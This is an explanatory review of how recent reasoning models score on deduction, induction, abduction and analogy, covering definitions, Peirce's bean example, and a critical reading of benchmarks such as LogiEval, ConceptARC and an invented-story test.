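# How well frontier reasoning models perform deductive, inductive, abductive and analogical reasoning

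## The four kinds of inference and how to tell reasoning from pattern matching

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and most leading models now use the approach. Researchers who test these models use a classification from logic and psychology that divides inference into deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. The scores bear on a larger dispute over whether a model that answers correctly has reasoned or has matched the question to similar material in its training text.

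### Definitions

Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Premises P₁, …, Pₙ entail a conclusion C, written P₁, …, Pₙ ⊨ C, when no possible situation makes every premise true and C false. For example, "All As are Bs" and "x is an A" entail "x is a B" whatever A, B and x stand for. Logicians call an argument valid when its form alone ensures that its premises entail its conclusion.

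Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule. Given pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the solver looks for a rule f with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair, and usually has to apply f to a new x as well. Different rules can fit the same cases. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both doubling, which gives 16 next, and adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The solver therefore needs some further basis for choosing a rule, commonly a preference for the simpler one.

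Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Given background knowledge B that does not entail the observation O, the solver looks for a hypothesis H that is consistent with B and, together with B, entails O. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. To explain this, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. The entailment formula is a simplification, since hardly any philosopher of science now thinks entailment is enough for explanation, as Douven notes in the entry's supplement, *Peirce on Abduction*. Producing candidate hypotheses and choosing the best of them are separate skills, and many tests cover only one.

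Analogy transfers a pattern of relations from one case to another. Its shortest form is the proportion "a is to b as c is to d", which is solved by finding a relation R that holds between a and b, then the d for which R holds between c and d. Longer arguments have the same structure. Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), describes them as arguing that a source S resembles a target T in known respects and S has a further feature Q, so T has Q or something like it. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes the last step as projection, in which whatever belongs to the shared system in the source but is still missing from the target becomes a candidate inference about the target.

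### Peirce's beans

The American philosopher Peirce showed how closely deduction, induction and abduction are related in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an article in the August 1878 issue of Popular Science Monthly. "Hypothesis" was his word for abduction at the time. His example has a rule, a case that falls under the rule, and a result, and each kind of inference takes two of these and infers the third.

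| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean from the bag is white. Case: this handful came out of the bag. | Result: the handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came out of the bag. Result: the handful is white. | Rule: every bean from the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean from the bag is white. Result: the handful is white. | Case: this handful came out of the bag. |

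Peirce's classification stops there, but his bean example can be extended to analogy. Suppose this bag has a white label and a second bag has a red one. White label is to white beans as red label is to red beans, so the second bag presumably holds red beans. The analogy transfers one relation from the first bag to the second, namely that the label and the beans are the same colour. Stating that relation as a general rule about labels would replace the analogy with an induction from a single bag and a deduction about the next one. Bartha reports that argumentation theorists disagree about whether arguments by analogy are a kind of deduction.

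Only the deduction guarantees its conclusion. The next bean out of the bag may be black, the handful on the table may come from another bag of white beans, and the shopkeeper may have run out of the right labels. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) give induction and abduction the same profile: both go beyond what the premises contain, and new information can overturn the conclusions of both. On Douven's account, they differ because abduction appeals to explanation and induction only to observed frequencies. This distinction isn't always clear, since someone who has seen many grey elephants may conclude that all elephants are grey because this best explains the run of grey ones. The philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special type of abduction.

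Researchers classify the same kind of test under different types of inference, which matters for anyone comparing scores. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the change to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes these puzzles as rule induction and analogical reasoning, while Salimi and colleagues classify a smaller version of them as abduction.

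### The fallacy inside abduction

The abductive row of the table has the form "if X then Y; Y; therefore X", which logic textbooks list as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. "Every bean from the bag is white" means that if a bean is from the bag, it is white. Abduction adds that the handful is white and concludes that it came from the bag. In an example from OpenStax's *Types of Inferences*, schools close whenever more than three inches of snow fall, and the schools are closed. Concluding that it snowed is invalid as a deduction, because a power outage or a hurricane warning also closes schools. It can still be a good abduction, because it offers snow only as something that would explain the closure.

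Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) built a test on this reversal in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. They took eight patterns of premise pairs and asked of each pair either what follows from it or what would explain the second premise. Nothing follows from "all C are B" and "these A are B", but "these A are C" would explain why these A are B. In all eight patterns, whenever one question has an answer, the correct reply to the other is "neither", so a solver has to attend to which question it faces.

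The models in that experiment are now outdated. GPT-4, without worked examples, got 72% of the deductive problems right and 42% of the abductive ones. It scored zero on the abductive problems where the correct answer was "neither". Those were exactly the problems where a valid deduction was available, so it may well have been answering the deductive question. The researchers also capped replies at ten tokens (word fragments), which left no room for a chain of thought.

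### Labels name tasks

The four names describe what a problem supplies and what it asks for, not how anyone solves it. Take the sequence 2, 4, 8 again, this time with a fourth term, 16. A solver can guess the rule "add 2, then 4, then 6", deduce that the fourth term should be 14, reject the guess and try doubling. The problem is inductive, but solving it this way is mostly deduction. Peirce's later account of science also combines different kinds of inference. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences, and induction evaluates the hypothesis using the test results.

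A task labelled as one kind of inference can also involve another. In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task they labelled deduction, which was to find truth values that make a set of interlocking logical formulas all true. They describe the workable method as starting from a provisional assignment, deriving its consequences, spotting a contradiction and revising, which is a cycle of guessing and checking. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used abductive tasks in which a model must recover a missing event. Part of that work is deductive, because the model must predict the state that the previous event left behind.

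People or models assign benchmark labels by reading the questions. For the exam questions in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed one of the four labels and three annotators settled it by majority vote. The same researchers describe CLUTRR, an older test built from short family stories, as a test of inductive reasoning. It asks how two relatives are related, and a model that already knows that a mother's brother is an uncle can answer by deduction alone. A high score on "induction" may therefore partly reflect deduction.

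### What reasoning models learn from

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and training adjusts the network to make attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Hu and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer, subtracted 2 for a missing or unreadable one, and added or subtracted 1 for format. They then weighted each attempt by (r − μ)/σ, where r is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.

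The method favours problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. It is much harder for a program to check whether an explanation is the best available, or whether a rule will hold beyond the cases at hand, because many hypotheses entail the same observation and many rules fit the same data. Zhu and colleagues describe existing training as aimed mainly at forward, deductive tasks such as mathematics and code, and Liu and colleagues find that evaluation favours mathematics, code and specialist knowledge.

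The tilt is a matter of convenience, though, and developers can correct it by setting closed problems with checkable answers. Hu and colleagues tested induction by hiding one term of a patterned sequence, and abduction by asking for the smallest set of assumptions that leads to a goal through a given network of rules. Training on each kind of inference separately raised the average scores of two older open models on mathematics, coding and science questions. When the researchers merged the three separately trained models into one, the best merge gave deduction a weight of 1.0, induction 0.2 and abduction 0.1. Since five of their seven test sets were mathematics, that ranking may reflect the choice of tests as much as the value of each skill. The closed problems also leave out part of what makes abduction hard in practice, where the complete list of rules isn't given.

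When the reward in this training depends on the final answer, a chain of thought that reaches the right number through faulty steps gets the same reward as a sound one.

### Four tests

Pattern matching here means answering based on resemblance to training material, so that success depends on features irrelevant to the inference. Researchers can't observe this directly in a finished answer, but they can change the problem's content, add inference steps or irrelevant details, compare the answer with the rule or explanation the model gives, or measure the computation inside the network.

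One test of reasoning is to change an argument's content but keep its form. Validity depends on form, so replacing beans with bacteria should not change the right answer. People often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency in Abe and colleagues' experiment, scoring 47% on abductive problems whose rule agreed with common sense and 35% on those whose rule contradicted it.

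For grid puzzles, the equivalent test is to keep the rule and change the grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 ARC-style puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model they ran, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Ordinary slips explain some of that gap. A solver that always had the right rule and drew 95% of grids correctly would complete all ten about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. The model's 23% is far lower, so it seems to have often used a partial rule, or one that happened to fit some grids. The researchers tested only open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, and the result may not hold for the strongest closed models.

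Passing such a test shows that the answer does not depend on the features the experimenter varied. Other irrelevant features may still matter, or the training text may already have contained the altered version. Failing shows that content affected the result at some stage, possibly before any inference began. On ConceptARC, the hand-made predecessor of Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, Beger and colleagues found that o3 solved 77% of tasks when the grids were given as numbers and 6% when they were given as images. With programming tools to help it read the images, o3 produced the right grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. Much of that failure came from reading the grid and drawing the answer.

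**Depth and distractors.** A procedure that works for three steps should work for thirty, and irrelevant facts should not change its result. Zhu and colleagues separate these two kinds of difficulty using invented stories in which objects change hands. Reasoning depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, while environment complexity covers the surrounding parallel chains of events, extra people and exchanges. According to *QMFOL* (2026), a generator of logic problems, most benchmarks raise overall complexity as they add rules, and it remains difficult to vary depth while keeping the rest fixed.

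A model's score can fall as chains of reasoning get longer even if it isn't pattern matching. A reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step chain without error only 37% of the time. A sudden collapse just past the depths common in training would more strongly suggest pattern matching. So would a large drop when distractors are added at the same depth, although the model could also be failing to pick out the relevant premises. Success at great depth is good evidence of a reusable procedure, provided that the training material did not contain problems just as deep. Outsiders cannot check this for commercial models, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small model from scratch.

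Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write down the rule behind each ConceptARC answer, then classified the rules by hand. The rule and the answer grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, but a rule can agree with a correct grid and still miss the intended idea. With text input and tools, o3 slightly outscored people, 76% to 73%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. For people this was about 7%, though roughly 19% of the human rules for correct answers could not be classified. In one task, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values and return the second smallest, which fitted every example and gave the right answer.

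The "second smallest" rule meets the formal definition of induction because it covers the cases, and Beger and colleagues do not count such rules as incorrect. But it depends on an irrelevant feature, the numbers that stand for colours in the text version of the puzzle. If the numbers are assigned differently, the rule can pick another colour. It took a written explanation to reveal this dependence.

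A stricter test checks whether a model can use one rule in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write each ARC rule as a program, sort valid from invalid examples, invent an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from output to input. The success rate on all five tasks together was 25 to 52 percentage points below ordinary ARC accuracy. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time on each of five independent tasks will succeed on all five only 59% of the time, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. It is more telling that the models often contradicted rules they had written down correctly, although each task began in a fresh session, so the model had to infer the rule again every time.

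If a model's stated rule matches its answer, the model may have used that rule, but it could also have written the rule afterwards to justify the answer. If they don't match, either the model didn't use the stated rule or it made a mistake in applying it.

**Computation inside the network.** As a model reads a puzzle, each layer of the network represents the text as long lists of numbers. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, have more similar numbers than puzzles that call for different ones. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure rose from 62% at the input to 73% in the middle layers, and it was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Visual features of the grids alone gave 60%. This suggests that the network's representations contain some information about the transformation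 beyond how the grids look.

The researchers stress that this is still a correlation. A network can hold information that it doesn't use in its answers, and this model completed all ten grids on fewer than a quarter of the puzzles. The evidence would be stronger if altering the internal numbers shifted the answer to match the corresponding operation, though the model might still reach the answer in other ways too. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because the structure may be in another layer or in a form that the measurement misses.

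Reasoning and pattern matching can be used together. Recognising a familiar pattern is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, which deduction can then check. This is roughly how people do mathematics. A model may also switch between the two from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues gave each of three models the same 48 puzzles three times, and the model's stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56% of the cases they could compare.

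## Benchmarks whose questions are labelled by kind of inference

The most direct way to compare a model's performance on the four kinds of inference is to label many questions by kind and average the model's scores under each label. Exams for law schools, business schools and civil services provide thousands of suitable questions. But questions under different labels also differ in topic, wording, difficulty and number of options, and these differences may account for most of the gap between two averages.

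### LogiEval

Liu and colleagues built LogiEval, a benchmark of 6,235 questions in English and Chinese, and released it in May 2025. They took the questions from practice material for exams such as the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the GMAT for business schools and the Chinese Civil Service Examination. They labelled each question by kind of inference and also sorted them into ten formats. More than half (3,402) are textual entailment questions, in which the solver has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Another 1,354 require the solver to analyse an argument. The smaller formats include family-relation puzzles, sequences, odd-one-out questions and invented languages to decode.

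The researchers tested seven reasoning models from early 2025, all now well behind the best available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Grok 3, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. Their overall scores ranged from 78.7% to 81.4%, and scores differed more between kinds of inference than between models.

| Kind | Questions | Lowest and highest score | Mean of the seven models |
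|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 379 | 83.1% to 90.5% | 87.1% |
| Abduction | 961 | 77.3% to 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Induction | 1,214 | 78.6% to 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Deduction | 3,681 | 72.6% to 78.2% | 75.9% |

Six of the seven models scored lowest on deduction. The seventh, DeepSeek-R1, scored less than a point lower on abduction than on deduction. The deduction results are surprising because the training of reasoning models favours deductive tasks.

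### Problems with the labels and totals

A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed a label for each question before the three annotators voted. Its instructions described each kind of inference by a typical question, such as "Given the rules, what must be true?" for deduction, "What pattern emerges?" for induction and "What probably caused this?" for abduction. A question's label could therefore depend on its wording rather than on the steps needed to solve it.

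It is hard to tell how well the annotators corrected this. The instructions in the paper's appendix are for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not for choosing among the four kinds of inference. The annotators' agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure may measure agreement about validity rather than about the kind of inference. The annotators had to be native speakers of English, but about 55% of the questions are in Chinese, according to *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author that appears to use the same collection.

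One of the two worked examples in the instructions has the premise "All birds fly" and the conclusion "Penguins fly", and is labelled invalid. Strictly, the argument is invalid because it lacks the premise that penguins are birds. But most readers would supply that premise, which makes the argument valid whether or not all birds fly. An annotator who followed this example might show belief bias by rejecting other arguments because their conclusions are false.

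The kinds of inference also overlap with the question formats, and scores vary far more between formats than between kinds. For example, o4-mini got 100% on questions about the essential part of something and 72% on family relations. On invented languages, Grok 3 got 92% and QwQ-32B got 55%. A different mix of formats under each label could easily produce the 11-point gap between analogy and deduction. Scores for each kind within each format would help show whether it does, but Liu and colleagues don't give them.

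LogiEval labels 1,214 questions inductive, but it has only 401 questions in the formats that most obviously ask for a pattern, which are sequences, odd-one-out questions and invented languages. At least 813 of the inductive questions must therefore come from other formats, such as textual entailment and argument analysis, so most of them are unlike finding the rule behind 2, 4, 8. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *DivLogicEval*. They think popular logic benchmarks may mix several reasoning skills.

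The deductive questions may also simply be harder, for people as well as models. Liu and colleagues report human accuracy for two formats, 85.2% on argument analysis and 92.3% on essential parts, but do not report it for any of the four kinds of inference.

The researchers compare models with people at several levels of difficulty, and conclude that the models fail on some questions of middling difficulty while solving some that most people miss. Each level has only seven results. Since there were seven models, a level may be a single question that every model answered, though the researchers don't specify this. The models scored zero at the level where 63% of people were right, and 100% at the level where 85% were. The researchers report the perfect score as a highly significant difference from people (p < 0.0001), but anyone with an 85% chance on each question would get all seven right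 about a third of the time.

Some of the totals are also wrong, or at least inconsistent with the scores for each kind of inference. Weighting DeepSeek-R1's four scores by the number of questions gives 79.4%, but Liu and colleagues report 81.4% and rank it first. On the weighted figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking would be first with 80.6%. Qwen3-235B's reported total is 78.7%, but its scores by kind imply 76.9% and its scores by format imply 82.5%. Errors of this size probably don't explain the whole gap between deduction and analogy, but they are larger than most of the differences between the models' totals, so the ranking of models is unreliable.

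### LogiEval-Hard

Liu and colleagues also selected a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that had proposed the labels, three times on the questions and kept the 1,617 that it usually got wrong. They expected a small model's failures to predict what larger models find difficult. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 81% on the full benchmark, scored 38% on the subset. It got 53% on analogy, 46% on abduction, and 36% each on induction and deduction.

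If the two models' errors had been unrelated, Gemini would still have scored about 81% on these questions. The drop to 38% means the models tend to fail on the same ones. Difficult logic would explain this, but so would ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong, so a set of questions chosen because a model failed them will also include faulty ones.

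The textual entailment questions, which make up 982 of the 1,617, show some sign of this. Gemini got 28% of them right, less than the 33% or so expected from guessing randomly among three options. With so many questions, bad luck is unlikely to explain the score. The model must have systematically chosen particular wrong options, either because it misread the questions in the same way as the small model or because the answer key was wrong. Someone would have to check the answers by hand to find out which.

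A more basic problem with the scores by kind is that Gemini's two results on inductive questions are inconsistent. It scored 84% on the full set of 1,214, which means about 194 wrong answers, but 36% on the 508 in the subset, which means about 325. A subset cannot contain more errors than the full set, and random variation between two runs would not produce a difference this large. Some questions may have had different labels in the two analyses. Whatever the cause, the subset is poor evidence about which kind of inference is hardest.

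Several statements in the text of the paper also conflict with its tables:

- According to the text, abduction makes up 32% of the hard subset. The table lists 239 abductive questions out of 1,617, or 15%.
- Liu and colleagues write that Gemini also failed on 82.3% of the small model's failures. A score of 38% means that it failed on 62%.
- They write that all seven models failed on 18.3% of the full benchmark. But the best score in each format limits how many questions every model could have missed, and these limits add up to about 14.5%.

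### A pooled comparison with a different ranking

Salimi and colleagues found that models were most accurate at deduction. For their 2026 survey of abduction, they collected accuracy figures from three 2025 studies, counting each combination of model, method and dataset as one result. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. They had no figures for analogy.

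They also paired results from the same model and method. Most pairs had an abductive score below 50% and a high deductive score, so the gap did not arise only because stronger models took the deductive tests. But the datasets in each pair differed, and the researchers advise caution because few studies have tested the same models on several kinds of inference under the same conditions.

The reversal is probably due partly to the answer format. LogiEval questions are multiple choice, usually with three options. This removes much of the difficulty of an abductive question, since the solver doesn't have to think of the explanation. It makes less difference to a deductive question, because the solver must still work out whether the statement follows. In several of the abductive datasets in the pooled comparison, the model must instead write an explanation or supply a missing fact. Salimi and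 colleagues' own tests support this account, since models were much better at ranking a list of medical diagnoses than at proposing them.

The answer options can also inflate scores on deduction. In RuleTaker, one of the ten deductive datasets in the pool, a model judges whether a statement is true or false given program-generated facts and rules. It can get half of these right by guessing, but would almost never guess a missing fact correctly.

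The medians also depend on what the datasets contain. The low figure for induction comes from only four datasets, one of which, CLUTRR, uses family stories that may test deduction instead. The abductive results range from everyday stories to fact-checking and artificial rule systems. A median over such a mixture depends on how many results each study contributed, and adding a few easy datasets could change it substantially.

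The results are also out of date, because the pool includes Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but no reasoning models. Training on long chains of thought may have improved induction and abduction more than deduction, but it is impossible to tell from these two comparisons because they share no models or questions.

### Reasoning steps in scientific papers

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles, along with points from the abstracts of the works cited. Each model had to reconstruct the argument behind the article's main idea as a tree of steps and label each step as deduction, induction or abduction in Peirce's sense. The study thus compared these three kinds of inference without using exam questions or answer options.

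Premises were also labelled by their role in the inference. A deduction needed a rule and a case, as in Peirce's bean example, an induction needed an observation and a common pattern, and an abduction needed existing knowledge and a phenomenon to explain. A program rejected steps whose premise labels did not belong together, such as a deductive case paired with abductive knowledge. Three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then voted on whether the conclusion of each remaining step followed, given the step's label. Their combined votes matched human annotations more than 88% of the time.

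The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, got only 41% of its steps right overall, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 16%. Among steps with the correct format, accuracy was higher, and deduction was again the weakest of the three kinds of inference, both on average and for seven of the ten models.

| Kind | LogiEval, mean of seven models | Pooled older studies, median | Steps in scientific papers, mean of ten models |
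|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 75.9% | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Induction | 82.0% | 28.8% | 55.9% |
| Abduction | 83.7% | 42.5% | 61.6% |
| Analogy | 87.1% | no data | not tested |

The judges had to hold deductive steps to a stricter standard than abductive ones, which only have to offer a reasonable explanation, so this result does not clearly confirm the LogiEval ranking. The introduction to a scientific article contains many plausible suggestions and few strict proofs. If a model labels a plausible step as deduction, the step will fail, though it would have passed as abduction.

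Leaving out badly formatted steps also distorts the comparison. GPT-4o had the lowest overall accuracy but the second-highest accuracy on deduction (63%), because the deduction score excludes most of its failures. Three of the tested models also served as judges, although this did not obviously help o3, which scored only 40% on deduction. Finally, the task is to describe reasoning that scientists have already done, so a model could fail at it and still be able to draw the same conclusions itself.

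### Saturation and contamination

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks, and counted a benchmark as saturated if at least one model had reached 80% accuracy. By that measure, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Models may have reached 80% on the older benchmarks because they improved or because of contamination, meaning that the questions had got into their training data. Deveci and Ataman write that the main cause is generally unknown.

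By their standard, LogiEval was saturated from the start, since three of the seven models scored above 80%. Liu, Weng and colleagues give later scores for twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These range from 78.5% to 83.0%, against 84% for people, and there is no breakdown by kind. (Scores from before 2025 under the same name are not comparable, because in *LogiCoT* (2023) "LogiEval" refers to an older suite of eight datasets.)

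There are reasons to doubt the new scores, which show almost no improvement after a year of rapid progress. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 79.06% is identical to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in the earlier paper. Ten of the twelve scores are also exact multiples of half a percentage point, which would be very unlikely if every model had answered 6,235 questions and the scores were unrounded. Either rounding or a sample of 200 questions would explain the pattern.

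If there really is a plateau near 80%, wrong answer keys might be part of the cause. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 questions from each of seven existing logic benchmarks. All three models scored at least 98.5% on two sets of puzzles, TruthQuest and ZebraLogic, but between 84.5% and 86% on FOLIO, which has premises written by people. Errors in FOLIO might explain some of this gap. The paper cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's translations into formal logic, and correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

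Contamination could raise LogiEval scores. Liu and colleagues manually review requests for access to the dataset, but its questions come from public practice material that may be in models' training text anyway. Two older public datasets, LogiQA and ReClor, draw on some of the same exams, and Liu, Weng and colleagues say that models are commonly trained on LogiQA. Exposure probably differs from exam to exam, so it could also change the ranking of the four kinds of inference.

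Liu, Weng and colleagues checked for memorised answers by shuffling the options and, separately, by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". They report that neither change lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models were not just recalling the letter or wording of the correct option. However, a model trained on a published explanation of the answer would still pass both checks.

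They then altered the questions more drastically, turning the four original options into statements I to IV and writing new options about which of those statements are true. If the original answer was option II, then "II or III is true" and "neither I nor IV is true" are both correct, while "II is not true" is wrong. The solver has to choose every correct option. The twelve models had scored between 52% and 74% on difficult questions in their original form, but scored between 5% and 38% on the altered questions. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 79.5% on the altered questions. Each model was tested on at most 60 of them.

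These scores are strikingly low, because a solver who knows the original answer needs only a short deduction to finish. The researchers examined 408 failures and found that the model misunderstood the logic in 21% of them and failed to turn its conclusions into a complete set of options in 90%, with some failures showing both problems. More than half of all responses stopped after one or two correct options, even though the model had recognised others in its chain of thought. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, since in one documented failure the model lost the point for including an option that the researchers describe as technically true.

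Zhang and colleagues found that models had a similar weakness on new problems, whose answers were checked more carefully. They began with 228 questions written by undergraduates who had studied logic, on which seven recent models scored 84% to 90%. AI agents rewrote these with more branches, distracting premises and sub-questions. Two other agents independently translated each problem into formal logic, solver programs computed the answers, and a human expert oversaw the checking. On the resulting 195 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78%, Claude Opus 5 scored 74% and the other five models scored between 45% and 58%.

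A problem counted as solved only if the model got every sub-question right, and each problem had nearly five on average. Accuracy on individual sub-questions ranged from 67% to 93%. At least half of each model's errors involved leaving out valid cases or including invalid ones. Six of the seven models left out valid cases more than twice as often as they included invalid ones, which suggests they ruled out possibilities too early. Misreading rules or conditions accounted for only 12% to 26% of errors.

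## An invented world that poses all four kinds of task

Generating all the questions from one artificial world removes many of the differences in topic, wording and format that make exam questions hard to compare. In a study published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues used a program that invents short stories and asks deductive, abductive, inductive and analogical questions about them. The best existing models got over 80% of the deductive questions right but only about 26% of the abductive ones, though the scoring was much harsher on abduction, which may account for a large part of the gap. On LogiEval, by contrast, deduction was the weakest of the four.

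### People, objects and relatives

One part of each story follows objects as they change hands. At any moment an object has an owner, a holder (who may have borrowed it) and a condition, either intact or broken. A gift, a sale or an exchange gives the object a new owner and holder. A loan or a return changes only the holder, and breaking or repairing the object changes only its condition. The program rejects impossible events, such as someone giving away an object they don't have.

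The rest of the story describes family relations, which never change. The program has nine basic labels, such as father, sister and friend, and 23 compound labels that combine two or three basic ones, such as aunt for a father's sister. It mixes the events and the family relations into one text and varies the wording. It assigns names without regard to sex, so one story has an Edward who is Cyril's sister.

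A much shorter story of the same type could read:

> Alice owns a red ball. Alice gives the ball to Bob. Bob lends the ball to Carol. Dan is the brother of Eve, Eve is the mother of Finn, and Dan is Finn's uncle. Gus is the brother of Hana, Hana is the mother of Ivy, and Gus is Ivy's uncle.

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | After all the events, who owns the ball? | Bob |
| Abduction | (With the sentence about the gift removed) What is missing from the story? | Alice gave the ball to Bob |
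| Induction | Jon is the brother of Kim, and Kim is the mother of Leo. What is Jon to Leo? | His uncle |
| Analogy | Dan is to Finn as Gus is to whom? | Ivy |

A solver answers the deductive question by updating the ball's owner and holder after each event. In the abductive question, Bob lends a ball that, according to the story, still belongs to Alice, so the solver has to infer that the ball passed to Bob in between. The program removes an event in three quarters of the abductive questions and a starting fact, such as Alice's ownership of the ball, in the rest. In the inductive question, the solver sees two or three examples of a family relation and has to apply the same rule to a new family. In the analogical question, it has to find the relation between Dan and Finn and follow the same relation from Gus.

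The inductive questions hardly require induction. As with CLUTRR's family stories, a model that has already learned the words for relatives can answer without the examples. The small models that Zhu and colleagues trained had also encountered all 19 rules used in these questions. Invented words for relatives would test induction better, because a model could learn their meanings only from the examples.

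### Depth and complexity

Reasoning depth runs from 1 to 10. The story about the ball has a depth of 2, counting the gift and the loan. Environment complexity has six levels. A level 1 story has five to eight people and follows one object. A level 6 story has 18 to 25 people and follows five objects. The same people handle several of the objects, and exchanges between people are frequent. Each level changes several of these features together, so we can't tell from the scores which one makes a story harder.

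The researchers generated 80 stories for each of the 60 combinations of depth and complexity, which produced over 21,000 test questions, about two thirds of them deductive.

However, depth applies only to events. A question about relatives takes two or three steps however deep the story is, while a deductive or abductive question can take ten. Deduction and abduction are therefore the only closely matched pair, but the counts in the appendix imply that the abductive questions start at depth 2, which makes them slightly deeper on average.

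### Strict scoring

A model has to write out its steps in a fixed format and then give its answer. It gets credit only if both match the program's solution:

correct = m_P ∧ m_A

Here m_P is 1 if all the steps match and 0 otherwise, and m_A is the same for the answer. Zhu and colleagues took this rule from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), which used it for computer-generated arithmetic problems. The rule prevents a model from scoring through lucky guesses, which would otherwise be common on questions such as whether an object is broken. However, a model also scores zero if it reasons correctly but sets out its steps differently.

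In a deductive solution, the model must give the object's starting state and its state after each event. In an abductive solution, it must work backwards from the last event, giving the state before and after every event and checking that neighbouring states agree. Existing models had to learn the format from three worked examples in the prompt, each matching the question in kind of task, depth and complexity.

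### Scores of existing models

Zhu and colleagues tested 18 existing models. The three strongest were Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, all released in March or April 2026, so newer models may do better. The table gives their scores, some others for comparison, and those of a small model that the researchers trained on the stories.

| Model | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy |
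|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 26.2% | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 26.5% | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.5% | 26.4% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 13.5% | 61.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.9% | 9.7% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10.6% | 1.3% | 52.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0% | 8.5% | 60.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.5% | 9.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Small model trained on the stories | 55.9% | 23.5% | 75.9% | 82.3% |

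All 18 models were weakest at abduction. The top three models did best on deduction, but several others did better on induction or analogy than on deduction.

The paper ranks models by a total that counts every question equally, so deduction dominates the total. Kimi-K2.6 comes first with 74.8%. If each kind of task counted equally, GLM-5.1 would be first with 64%, and one of the researchers' own small models would almost match GPT-5.4, at about 61%.

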